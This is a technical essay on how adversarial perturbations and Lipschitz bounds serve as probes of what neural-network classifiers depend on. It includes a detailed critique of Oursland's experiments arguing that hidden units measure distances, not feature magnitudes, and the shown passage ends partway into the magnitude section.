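# Using adversarial perturbations to find what a neural network's decisions depend on

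## How adversarial perturbations are found and used as a probe

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen by an optimisation procedure to make the classifier give a different answer. The altered image often looks the same as the original to a person, while much larger changes of other kinds may leave the classifier's answer as it was. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of adversarial perturbations to computer security, where Biggio and co-workers showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by solving a minimisation problem over its input.

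Some researchers also use the contrast between harmful small changes and harmless large ones to test what a network's decisions depend on. They alter one property of its inputs or internal values and infer from the damage whether the network relies on that property. Such tests have served as evidence for three accounts of what a hidden unit's value means. The value could be a distance from a learned reference point, the strength of a feature, or only one coordinate of a direction, in which case the information lies in many units together.

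### The parts of a small classifier

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show how the tests work. Its input is a vector x of n numbers. For MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, these are the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image. The network computes

u = Wx + b
h = φ(u)
z = Vh + c

Each row of the weight matrix W holds the weights of one hidden unit. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, its bias, to get its pre-activation, one entry of u. A fixed nonlinear function φ turns the pre-activation into the unit's activation, one entry of h. The two choices of φ that matter here are ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and Abs, which takes the absolute value. The final linear layer, or readout, combines the activations into one score per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, and the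 margin is the largest logit minus the second largest. Softmax converts the logits to probabilities without changing their order.

Training adjusts W, b, V and c to reduce a loss J, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Accuracy is the share of inputs the network classifies correctly.

The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the length of a vector. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries; the max norm is the largest entry in absolute value. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines both as members of one family. For example, adding 0.01 to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image is a change of 0.01 in the max norm and 0.28 in the Euclidean norm, while adding 0.28 to a single pixel is a change of 0.28 in both.

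The arithmetic below uses a toy network with four inputs, two ReLU units and two classes. The units have weights (2, −1, 1, −2) and (−1, 2, −1, 1) and zero biases, and each unit's activation is the score for one class. For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4), the pre-activations are 0.5 and 0.1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the network chooses the first class with a margin of 0.4.

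### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and posed the search for them as a minimum-distortion problem. Write f(x) for the class that the network assigns to x, and let l be some other class. The task is to find the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l and every entry of x + r between 0 and 1.

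The norm is Euclidean, and the second condition keeps the result a valid image. The minimum norm is the distance from x to the nearest image that the network puts in class l.

In the toy network, we can solve the problem by hand. The margin falls fastest along the difference between the two rows of weights, (−3, 3, −2, 3), which has length √31 ≈ 5.57. A step of 0.4/5.57 ≈ 0.072 in that direction therefore reduces a margin of 0.4 to zero, and any longer step changes the class.

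For a real network the exact solution is out of reach, and Szegedy and colleagues approximated it. They replaced the requirement f(x + r) = l with a penalty and minimised

λ|r| + J(x + r, l)

with the pixels still confined to the range from 0 to 1. The loss term pulls the image towards class l, and the weight λ sets the price of distortion. Their optimiser was box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard method that uses gradients and an estimate of curvature, and they searched over λ for a setting at which the resulting image did receive the label l. The procedure would be exact if the loss were convex. For neural networks it is not, so the optimiser can miss a shorter route, and each distortion it finds is an upper limit on the true minimum.

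The distortions on MNIST were small. Szegedy and colleagues measured them as the root-mean-square change per pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified only 1.64% of ordinary test images, but an average distortion of 0.058 (a Euclidean length of about 1.6 over 784 pixels) reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%. With 200 units per layer, the average distortion was 0.065. For AlexNet, a much larger classifier of photographs, the average distortion for 64 randomly chosen examples was about 0.0065.

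The same experiments covered classifiers with no hidden layer, in which the logits are weighted sums of the pixels. These needed average distortions of between 0.062 and 0.14, depending on how heavily training penalised large weights. The classifier that needed 0.14 also misclassified a fifth of ordinary test images, so a large minimum distortion does not show that a classifier is good. The lowest figure, 0.062, is about the same as for the networks with hidden layers. A linear classifier cannot contain small, scattered pockets, so its adversarial examples do not fit the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the input space, scattered so densely that one is near almost every image.

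### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linearity itself is the cause. Take a single weighted sum w·x and add a perturbation η to the input:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose that no coordinate of η may exceed ε in absolute value, which is a limit on its max norm. The sum then rises most when every coordinate of η has size ε and the same sign as its weight, that is, when η = ε sign(w). The increase is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the mean absolute weight is m, this comes to

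w·η = εmn.

The limit on each coordinate does not depend on the number of inputs, but the shift in the score grows with it. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.05, the shift is about 0.4 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and about 75 for the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour photograph. This assumes that m stays fixed. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n as inputs are added, the shift grows only as √n. Many changes that are each too small to notice thus add up to a large change in the score if their signs match those of the weights.

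The argument suggests a quick attack on networks with hidden layers as well. If the loss is roughly linear in the input near x, its gradient takes the place of w, and the most damaging change within the limit is

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the weights and biases and y for the correct class. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient computation, where the minimum-distortion search needs a whole optimisation for each image.

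In the toy network, the gradient of the loss points along (−3, 3, −2, 3), so its signs are (−, +, −, +). With ε = 0.05, the input becomes (0.55, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45) and the logits move from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.35, so the network now predicts the second class. The difference between the logits has shifted by 0.55. This matches the formula, since the vector's four entries have a mean absolute value of 2.75 and 0.05 × 2.75 × 4 = 0.55.

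Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST with ε = 0.25. They justified this size by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits. A softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of them and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. For a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s, the method is exact because the model is linear up to its last step, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The method is fast, but a change of 0.25 in every pixel is about four times the root-mean-square distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed for their small networks.

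These error rates show that the attack works, but not that the explanation is right. A network of ReLU units is exactly linear only within a region of inputs that activate the same units, and the slope can change at each border. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found that many such regions seem to lie between an image and its adversarial version, and that the directions chosen by the fast gradient sign method tend to cross more of them than random directions do. This rules out strict linearity around an input, but it does less to undermine the argument that many small contributions add up, since slopes in neighbouring regions may still be similar. When Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the logits of a maxout network against ε, they saw a few long, nearly straight pieces.

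### Bounds on sensitivity

Both methods search for a change that does damage. Szegedy and colleagues also worked from the other end and asked how much damage any change of a given size could do. A function F has a Lipschitz bound L if

‖F(x + r) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

for every x and r, so that the output never moves by more than L times the movement of the input. One can compute such a bound layer by layer. Multiplication by a weight matrix stretches a vector by at most the matrix's largest singular value, and biases cancel when one subtracts two outputs. ReLU never moves two values further apart, and neither does Abs, so each contributes a factor of 1. The bound for the whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers, which for the small classifier above means the largest singular value of W times that of V.

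Together with the margin, the bound yields a guarantee. Brau and colleagues give the general theorem; for the Euclidean norm, no change shorter than

margin / (√2 · L)

can alter the predicted class. The factor √2 covers the case in which a change lowers the winning logit and raises its rival at once. In the toy network L is about 3.96 and the guaranteed radius about 0.0715, just under the true distance of 0.0718.

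Real networks are far from this agreement. For the eight weight layers of AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds between 2.75 and 11. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, even without the normalisation layers. They warned that a large bound does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because actual inputs may never reach the limit it sets. A small bound does guarantee that no adversarial example exists within a certain radius.

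The product bound can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained small networks with only two inputs, for which a grid search gives a good estimate of the true constant. For a four-layer network, the product bound was 33 and the grid search found 6.6. For ten layers, the bound was 19,248 and the grid search found about 17. The bound is computed as if the direction each layer stretches most fed exactly into the direction the next layer stretches most, but in practice these directions rarely line up. Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, even for two-layer networks. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, obtained significantly tighter bounds by considering only inputs from a given region. The product bound is still widely used, and *Improved Scalable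 Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, despite being conservative.

For any one input, the distance to the nearest change of class is at least the guaranteed lower bound and at most the length of the shortest perturbation found by a search. Neither bound shows what in the input the network responds to.

### From attack to probe

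To test whether a network's decisions depend on a property P of the inputs or of the hidden layer, researchers change P by a known amount, hold everything else fixed, and measure accuracy again. They conclude that the decisions depend on P if accuracy falls, and that they do not if it holds steady. Oursland (2024) states this rule in nearly the same terms in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, but says more cautiously that stable accuracy "suggests" that the features in question are not critical.

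Perturbations can also target a network's internal activations. Szegedy and colleagues generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer, as well as for the input, and used them in training. Ren, Luo and Li (2026) explain in *APEX* that changing the input alters hidden activations only in ways that the earlier layers can produce. Editing the activations directly removes this restriction, so they add random noise to each hidden layer while keeping the input and weights fixed. They record the noise level at which the network gives its original answer in half or fewer of the repeated runs.

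Oursland cites the papers by Szegedy and Goodfellow and their colleagues as the source of his method. He designed his perturbations by hand, though, instead of using an optimiser to find the most harmful change, so they are not adversarial in the sense those papers use. They add an offset to a unit's value, multiply it by a scale factor or clip it at a maximum. As in the earlier work, he infers that a network depends on something if changing it damages the network's performance.

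Perturbations found by search support different conclusions from those designed by hand. A successful search proves that a harmful change of a certain size exists, but a search may fail only because it was poor. Brau and colleagues describe a long run of defences that withstood the known attacks until someone tuned a better one. Even a successful search doesn't identify the property the network depends on, because the optimiser was free to change anything. Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the optimal perturbation for their classifier of 3s and 7s, a very simple model, and remarked that a human observer would not readily connect it with the difference between the two digits. One remedy is to look at what the attack does inside the network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) includes a preliminary attempt at this, comparing a large vision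 model's internal features on clean and adversarial images.

A hand-designed perturbation is attractive because the experimenter can say from the start what it changes, but it tests only one direction. In the toy network, adding 0.25 to both pre-activations gives logits of 0.75 and 0.35, so the margin is still 0.4. Subtracting 0.25 from the first and adding 0.25 to the second is a change of exactly the same length, but it reverses the decision. An experimenter who tried only the first change would conclude that the network tolerates offsets. Stable accuracy under a hand-designed change therefore shows only that this change was harmless at this size, and a search might still find a harmful one nearby.

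With either kind of perturbation, the step from accuracy to dependence rests on assumptions that the measurement does not check:

1. The manipulation changes P and nothing else that could affect the decision. This is a strong demand inside a network, where one number may reflect several properties at once.

2. The sizes of different perturbations are comparable. A claim that a network is sensitive to small changes in one property and robust to large changes in another needs a common scale. Goodfellow and colleagues ran into a version of the problem when they trained networks with perturbed hidden layers: units without an upper limit on their activations simply grew very large activations, next to which the perturbation was small.

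3. The altered network still works in its usual way. Direct edits can create off-distribution activations, internal states that no ordinary input produces, and a failure there may have little to do with how the network handles real images.

4. Later layers pass the effect on. If the readout cancels the change, or if other units carry the same information, accuracy will hold steady even though the network ordinarily uses P.

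5. Accuracy is a fine enough measure. It registers a change only when the winning class changes, so a perturbation that cut the toy network's margin from 0.4 to 0.05 would appear to have done nothing.

6. The manipulated quantity is the one that the theory is about. Adding a constant to a unit's value tests whether the network measures distance only if that value is a distance in the first place, and if a rival theory would predict a different result.

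## The case that networks decide by distance

Alan Oursland, an independent researcher, has argued in a series of papers that hidden units measure distances. On this distance reading, a small activation means the input is close to a prototype, a reference point the network has learned. On the more familiar magnitude reading, a large activation indicates that some feature is strongly present in the input. Oursland calls this an intensity metric and traces it to the threshold neuron that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943.

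Oursland's argument begins with algebra that connects the linear layers of neural networks with the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure in statistics (*Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, 2024).

### From Mahalanobis distance to a hidden unit

Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, which is a drawback when data points form an elongated cluster. A point two units from the centre is unremarkable in a direction in which the cluster is wide, but an outlier in a direction in which it is narrow. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by counting in standard deviations. For a cluster with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, it is

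D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The covariance matrix has perpendicular principal directions q₁, q₂, and so on, each of length 1, along which the data vary without correlation. If σ₁, σ₂, and so on are the standard deviations in these directions, then

D(x)² = (q₁·(x − μ)/σ₁)² + (q₂·(x − μ)/σ₂)² + …

Each bracket gives the number of standard deviations between x and the mean in one direction. Take a single direction, drop the index and multiply out:

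|q·(x − μ)/σ| = |w·x + b|, with w = q/σ and b = −q·μ/σ.

The right-hand side is the activation of a hidden unit with weights w, bias b and the Abs function. The weights encode the direction and scale, and the bias encodes the position of the mean.

For example, if a cluster has mean (3, 1) and a standard deviation of 2 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the formulas give weights (0.3, 0.4) and a bias of −1.3. For the point (5, 5) the activation is |1.5 + 2 − 1.3| = 2.2, so the point lies 2.2 standard deviations from the mean in this direction.

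The match is exact, but it holds for any Abs unit, whether its weights are trained or random. For a unit with weights w and bias b, the activation is the distance from μ along q, in multiples of σ, where q = w/‖w‖, σ = 1/‖w‖ and μ is any point at which w·x + b = 0. The derivation therefore shows that a unit can be described as measuring a distance, but experiments are needed to determine whether μ and σ correspond to anything in the data.

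A single unit also measures much less than the full Mahalanobis distance. Its activation is zero on a flat surface through the mean (in two dimensions, a line). In the example, the point (11, −5) is ten units away from the mean, yet the unit's activation there is |3.3 − 2 − 1.3| = 0. To recover the full distance, the network would have to add up the squared activations of units for all the principal directions, but an ordinary readout adds up unsquared activations, some of them with negative weights. Rotating the standardised coordinates leaves D(x) unchanged, so a set of units that don't line up with the principal directions can also encode the same distance.

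### How ReLU fits in

A ReLU unit gives zero for every negative pre-activation, so it cannot measure distance on both sides of a mean. Oursland connects it with Abs through the identity

|u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u).

Two ReLU units with opposite weights and biases together compute the same function as one Abs unit. But a trained network need not contain such pairs, and Oursland also gives an account of a single ReLU unit.

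Picture five clusters of inputs, a to e, in order of their pre-activations, and suppose that the unit's target is c. An Abs unit puts its boundary, the set of inputs with a pre-activation of zero, through the middle of c, so that c has the smallest activations. A ReLU unit puts its boundary at the upper edge of c. It then gives zero to a, b and c alike, and positive values to d and e. The Abs unit selects one cluster and the ReLU unit selects a set, which later layers can narrow down by combining several units. (Oursland uses the term "decision boundary" for this boundary, but it belongs to one hidden unit and does not separate the network's classes.)

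For ReLU, distance from a prototype is a looser idea than the derivation suggests, because an input far beyond a on the negative side counts as a perfect match for the unit even if it looks nothing like c.

Some units are most active for the inputs they seem to detect, which seems to count against the distance reading. Oursland answers that a unit that responds strongly to images of a 0 may measure how far an image is from all the other digits. He accepts that describing the unit by intensity or by distance leads to the same result, but he prefers distance because statistics has well-defined measures of it, and he has found no equivalent for intensity.

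### The offset, scale and clip experiment

To find out whether trained networks really work this way, Oursland ran a perturbation experiment on MNIST. His networks have one hidden layer, with an extra perturbation layer between each unit's weighted sum and its nonlinear function. This layer replaces the pre-activation u with

min(scale · u + offset, clip).

During training, the scale was 1, the offset was 0 and the clip was infinite, so the layer had no effect. Oursland then changed these settings without further training.

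He trained both ReLU and Abs networks for 5,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with one weight update per epoch, and repeated each experiment 20 times. He measured accuracy on the training images to see how the perturbations affect features learned during training. Without perturbation, the ReLU networks classified 98.33% of the training images and 95.61% of the test images correctly. The Abs networks reached 99.99% and 95.29%.

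The offset tests for dependence on distance by moving the units' boundaries. If the features a network uses lie close to those boundaries, accuracy should fall. Oursland set the size of each unit's offset as a percentage of the range of values that the unit takes over the training images.

He had no statistical theory for magnitude and chose two operations by rule of thumb. Scaling changes large values much more than small ones. Clipping caps each unit's activations at a percentage of its maximum, which erases the differences among large activations. The table shows some of his results.

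| Perturbation | Abs accuracy (%) | ReLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 98.33 |
| Scale to 1% | 94.76 | 75.33 |
| Scale to 10% | 99.98 | 98.10 |
| Scale to 1000% | 99.99 | 98.33 |
| Clip at 10% of maximum | 71.05 | 87.56 |
| Clip at 50% of maximum | 99.60 | 98.14 |
| Offset −25% | 49.03 | 90.24 |
| Offset −10% | 86.25 | 96.55 |
| Offset −5% | 95.49 | 97.78 |
| Offset +5% | 95.00 | 97.62 |
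| Offset +10% | 81.40 | 96.31 |
| Offset +25% | 23.43 | 81.60 |

Oursland concludes that both kinds of network classify mainly by distance. Activations can grow tenfold, or lose the top half of their range, with almost no effect on accuracy, so their exact size does not seem to matter. But moving the boundaries by a small fraction of the range reduces accuracy, so the networks must depend on where inputs lie relative to those boundaries.

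He explains the greater fragility of the Abs networks in the same terms. A small shift moves an Abs unit's boundary off cluster c, so the smallest activations then belong to a different cluster or to none. The same shift only makes a ReLU unit gain or lose a cluster at the edge of its set.

### Checking the conclusion against the numbers

The results for Abs fit this account well. A 5% offset lowers these networks' accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, and a 10% offset lowers it by 14 to 19. The evidence is much weaker for ReLU, the more widely used function. A 5% offset in either direction lowers accuracy by less than one point, and a 10% offset lowers it by about two. Oursland describes a rapid decline for both architectures, but in the ReLU networks it starts only at larger offsets.

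Clipping activations at 10% of the maximum lowers the ReLU networks' accuracy by about 11 points. An offset of 10% lowers it by less, although the two percentages do not represent changes of equal size. The networks evidently use differences among activations above the 10% mark. Oursland describes the evidence from the magnitude tests as less conclusive than that from the offsets.

The scaling results are weaker evidence than they seem. Scaling the activations multiplies all the logits by a common factor, apart from the readout's bias, so their order stays almost unchanged. Oursland considers a related explanation, that the normalisation inside the loss function masks the effect of scaling, but objects that this would not explain why accuracy drops when activations shrink to 1%. The readout's bias could explain the drop, because it does not shrink with the activations and so comes to dominate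 the logits.

His significance tests don't settle the matter. He reports that the changes in accuracy are not statistically significant (p > 0.05) for scaling between 10% and 200% or for clipping at 50% and above, but his appendix contradicts this. At 10% scaling, the p-value is about 0.00003 for Abs and 0.000000003 for ReLU, although accuracy falls by only 0.01 and 0.23 points. Both p-values are even smaller for clipping at 50%.

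The tests also appear to be faulty. If they compared each row with the baseline, the baseline row would have a test statistic of zero. Its values are instead −1.3 for Abs and −3.6 for ReLU in the scaling results, −26.5 and −28.1 for clipping, and −42.8 and −40.0 for offsets. The statistics change sign partway down each column, as they would if the test compared each row with some intermediate accuracy, such as an average over all the settings. Whatever the cause, readers cannot use the p-values to tell which perturbations made a difference and have to rely on the accuracies.

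There is a further problem with the offset formula. For an offset of p, Oursland gives the settings as

scale = (1 − p) · r and offset = p · r,

where r is the unit's range. Read literally, this multiplies each unit by its own range even when p is zero and nothing should change. The intended scale may have been 1 − p. This would fit his stated aim of keeping large activations in place: if the range starts at zero, a value at the top moves from r to (1 − p)·r + p·r, which is r again. It would also fit the results for an offset of 100%. Every unit would then have the same value for every image, and the accuracies of 9.78% and 9.41% are about what a network gets by always giving the same answer. On this interpretation, though, the test is not a pure shift. An offset of 25% also shrinks the differences between activations by a quarter.

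Clipping is a poor test of magnitude in Abs networks, at least with the formula as printed, because the cap acts on the pre-activation and limits only positive values. With a cap of 5, a pre-activation of 30 produces an activation of 5, but a pre-activation of −30 is unchanged and produces an activation of 30. Without the cap, both would produce 30. The Abs networks lose 29 points when clipped at 10%, but some of this loss may come from this distortion and not from the removal of large activations. In a ReLU unit the cap works as intended, because negative pre-activations become zero anyway.

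Oursland also posted the paper on Qeios, a platform for preprints and open peer review. In a February 2025 review there, *Review of: "Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics"*, Valle (2025) found the topic intriguing but asked for more rigour. He could not tell whether the scale was (1 − p)·r or p, and he could not find the values of r that Oursland used. The paper's description of the architecture implies 784 hidden units, but the published code has 128. Valle also doubted that results from a network with one hidden layer would apply to modern deep architectures.

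His main concern was that the paper does not define its distance metric clearly or explain how offsets, scaling and clipping relate to distance and intensity. The Mahalanobis derivation partly addresses this by showing what distance an Abs unit could measure. But it does not predict how accuracy should change when someone moves the boundary, which the experiment requires.

Oursland also admits that his experiment cannot rule out intensity, because researchers have no agreed definition of an intensity feature. Some take the feature to be present when a unit reaches its maximum, others when its value falls within a certain range. He suspects that there is nothing to define, and compares the search for a statistical meaning of intensity to a search for Bigfoot. If the intensity reading makes no definite prediction, the scaling and clipping results can't easily show that it fails, so they are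 at best weak evidence for distance.

### Networks forced to use one representation

In a follow-up, *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, Oursland (2025) built networks whose output layer had to represent classes in one of the two ways and, instead of perturbing them, checked how well they learned.

The design relies on the loss function, which rewards a network for giving the correct class the largest logit. Oursland added a second nonlinear function after the readout so that no output can be negative. In his intensity condition, which consists of the networks ReLU2 and Abs2, these outputs are the logits, so the correct class must have the largest output. In ReLU2-Neg and Abs2-Neg, a last step reverses the sign of every output, so the correct class must have the smallest output before the reversal, as if the output were a distance from that class. He left out the readout's bias in the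 main experiment so that the network could not reverse its weights and use the bias to shift the results back into the positive range.

All hidden layers had 128 units. Training again took 5,000 epochs with 20 repetitions, and this time Oursland reported accuracy on test images. The paper contains two sets of figures for the same four networks, one in its table of results and one in its discussion:

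| Network | Correct class must have | Accuracy in results table (%) | Accuracy in discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no constraint | 96.62 ± 0.17 | not given |
| ReLU2 | largest output | 56.31 ± 19.31 | 47.20 ± 12.00 |
| ReLU2-Neg | smallest output | 96.46 ± 0.17 | 94.93 ± 0.15 |
| Abs | no constraint | 95.87 ± 0.22 | not given |
| Abs2 | largest output | 95.95 ± 0.17 | 95.35 ± 0.17 |
| Abs2-Neg | smallest output | 92.25 ± 2.07 | 90.08 ± 2.56 |

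The paper later reports the figures in its results table as the outcome of 50,000 epochs of training, so they may not come from the 5,000-epoch experiment. The paper's test statistics also fit the figures in the discussion better than those in the table. For the comparison of Abs2 with Abs2-Neg, Oursland reports a t statistic of 8.97; the figures in the discussion give about 9 and those in the table about 8. Elsewhere he calls ReLU2-Neg statistically comparable to the ordinary ReLU network but reports p < 0.001 for the difference between them, which is small in practice but statistically significant.

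In both sets, and in a further run with the readout's bias restored, ReLU2 fails badly and ReLU2-Neg recovers almost completely. Oursland takes this as support for a bias towards distance in networks with ReLU. The Abs networks show the opposite pattern. Abs2, which must represent the correct class by a large output, does as well as the unconstrained Abs network, while Abs2-Neg, with its distance-like output, loses several points and varies much more between runs. Oursland acknowledges that this complicates his hypothesis.

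Oursland attributes the failure of ReLU2 to output units that become permanently inactive, an explanation that does not require a preference for distance. With ten classes, any given class is the wrong answer for about 90% of the images, so training mostly pushes its output down. Once a ReLU output's pre-activation is negative for every image, its output and gradient are always zero, and training can no longer reactivate it. Oursland found that 33% of the output units in ReLU2 were permanently inactive and that 53.5% were active for less than 5% of the inputs. The network cannot choose a class whose output unit is inactive when another class has a positive output. If a third of the classes have permanently inactive units, accuracy cannot rise much above two thirds.

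The sign reversal in ReLU2-Neg keeps its output units from dying. Lowering the logit of a wrong class now means raising the output before the reversal, so the 90% of images that belong to other classes keep the unit active. Abs units cannot die in this way because they have a non-zero slope on both sides of the boundary. Abs2 is therefore a useful control. Like ReLU2, it has to use a large value for the correct class, but it has no dead units and learns normally. This suggests that ReLU2 fails because of its dead outputs, not because of that requirement.

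Oursland offers a geometric theory, formed after seeing the results, to explain the weakness of Abs2-Neg. For an Abs output to be close to zero for its class, its boundary should pass through the best centre of that class in the space of the 128 hidden activations. But a flat boundary in that space depends on many points, and he argues that the other points will be less suitable and may lie near other classes. Abs2 has more freedom because its boundary can pass near the centres of any of the nine wrong classes, and he counts 9¹²⁸ possible combinations.

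He tested it by replacing the readout with a layer called OffsetL2, which computes for each class i

yᵢ = ‖αᵢ ⊙ (h − μᵢ)‖.

Here h is the vector of hidden activations, μᵢ is a learned reference point for the class, and αᵢ holds one learned weight per hidden unit. The symbol ⊙ means that each weight multiplies the corresponding entry of the difference. Unlike |w·x + b|, this is a distance from a single point, and if none of the weights is zero, the output is zero only at μᵢ.

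After 50,000 epochs, the version with Abs hidden units reached 97.61% accuracy, or 97.56% with a sign reversal. The version with ReLU hidden units reached 97.33%, or 97.36% with a sign reversal. All four networks beat the ones without OffsetL2, which reached at most 96.62%. Accuracy varied little between runs.

Oursland regards these results as validation of his framework, since a single explicit prototype removed the gap between the reversed and unreversed networks. The results support his explanation for Abs2-Neg. But the networks learned equally well whether the correct class had to be the farthest from its reference point or the nearest, which is not what one would expect from a preference for small values. OffsetL2 may also be more accurate because it has two learned numbers per hidden unit and class, where a linear readout without bias has one, and because it can draw curved boundaries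 between classes. A layer designed to compute distances may classify digits well even if an ordinary linear layer does not compute distances.

The follow-up is also about the output layer, where the representations are forced, while the offset experiment was about the hidden units. A network whose outputs behave like distances could still have hidden units that signal the strength of features.

### Later papers that start from the distance reading

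Oursland has since used the distance reading as a premise. In December 2025 he published a paper on what happens when a network's outputs are distances and training uses a standard loss. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, which he revised in July 2026, considered objectives of the form

L = log(exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + …),

where dⱼ is the input's distance from component j, for instance one of several clusters. The derivative of L with respect to dⱼ is −rⱼ, with

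rⱼ = exp(−dⱼ) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + …).

The numbers rⱼ add up to 1. Statisticians call them responsibilities because, in a model that treats data as a mixture of clusters, each one is the probability that a particular cluster produced the input. For distances of 1, 2 and 4, the responsibilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so the nearest component receives most of the training signal.

Expectation–maximisation (EM), the classical method for fitting such mixtures, alternates between computing responsibilities and updating each component in proportion to them. Oursland argues that gradient descent on L does both at once. He extends the analysis to ordinary classifiers, by treating each logit as a negative distance, and to attention, which language models use to weight the parts of their input.

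This argument does not test the distance reading. Oursland writes that the identity is purely algebraic and holds for arbitrary scores, and that a network performs the same computation on either reading. The distance reading is the reason for calling the process inference. He cites only the two MNIST papers as direct tests of that reading.

The link to the Mahalanobis distance is also looser than Oursland suggests. He argues that exponentiating a Mahalanobis distance recovers the Gaussian density it came from, but that density is proportional to exp(−D²/2), while the objective above uses exp(−d). Along a single direction, the latter is a Laplace density, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. In an extension of the argument, he uses the squared distance with a term for each component's volume, and obtains an exact Gaussian mixture.

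Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, built a network to these specifications by training a single layer of 64 ReLU units on MNIST without labels. The loss is lower when at least one unit has a low value for each image. One penalty keeps each unit's value from becoming constant, and another keeps the units from duplicating one another.

Most of the experiments test the theory about training. For 8,192 random values, without a trained network, the gradients matched the responsibilities to within 0.00000005, as expected because the match is an algebraic identity. When Oursland trained with the main loss alone, all 64 units collapsed to nearly constant values. Adding the first penalty prevented this, but the units became near copies of one another. Adding the second penalty reduced his measure of redundancy from 1,875 to 29.

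Oursland also compared the layer with a standard sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a small number of active units. A linear classifier trained on the layer's activations reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for the autoencoder. Both were basic, untuned versions. He estimates that the same kind of classifier reaches about 92% on the raw pixels.

None of this shows how an ordinary classifier uses its units, because the loss itself makes a low value count as a good match. The closest thing to independent evidence is that the learned weights look like digits when displayed as images, which Oursland takes as a sign that the units have become prototypes. But in the Mahalanobis derivation, the weights encode a direction and the cluster's mean affects only the bias, so the derivation does not predict weights that look like a typical member of the cluster.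 Oursland describes each digit shape as a region of one sign surrounded by the other. A matching digit lowers the unit's activation, as the distance reading requires, only if the weights within the shape are mostly negative. If they are mostly positive, the digit raises the activation, as it would in an ordinary feature detector.

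## The case that networks decide by magnitude

The idea that a unit detects a feature is as old as the artificial neuron. McCulloch and Pitts's threshold neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough. According to Oursland, Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, turned this yes-or-no output into a graded one, f(w·x + b).

The geometry of a weighted sum supports the magnitude reading. The sum equals

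w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the weights and the input. Among inputs of equal length, the sum is largest for the one that points in the same direction as w. A unit in the first layer therefore has a preferred pattern, namely its own weights, and its pre-activation rises as the input comes to resemble that pattern.

### Inputs that maximise a unit

Units in deeper layers have no weights on individual pixels, so researchers use activation maximisation to look for the patterns that activate them most strongly. They start from an image, often random noise, then repeatedly compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels and take a small step along it. The procedure is similar to an adversarial attack, but it increases a hidden unit's activation instead of the loss, and the image may end up far from its starting point.

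The search needs some limit on the image, because a weighted sum has no maximum without one. In the toy network, the first unit has weights (2, −1, 1, −2). If pixels must lie between 0 and 1, its activation peaks at 3 for the image (1, 0, 1, 0), compared with 0.5 for the example input used earlier. A search for the minimum would reveal much less, because the unit gives zero for half of all possible images, including a blank one, and no single one of these could show what it responds to.

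Oursland replies that researchers simply assume that a maximum represents the learned feature. Activation maximisation explores only one end of a unit's range, so it can't refute his alternative, that the unit measures distance from everything else. But when the resulting image shows something recognisable, the magnitude reading gives the shorter description.

### What the training loss rewards

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the network assigns to the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the correct logit is −(1 − p), and with respect to any other logit it is that class's probability. Each training step therefore pushes the correct logit up and the others down. The push weakens as p approaches 1 but never reaches zero.

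A network can reduce this loss by making its activations larger. In the toy network, softmax converts the margin of 0.4 into a probability of 60% for the first class. Multiplying both activations by ten raises the margin to 4 and the probability to 98%. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) cites earlier work for the conclusion that cross-entropy forces the activations just before the readout to be large.

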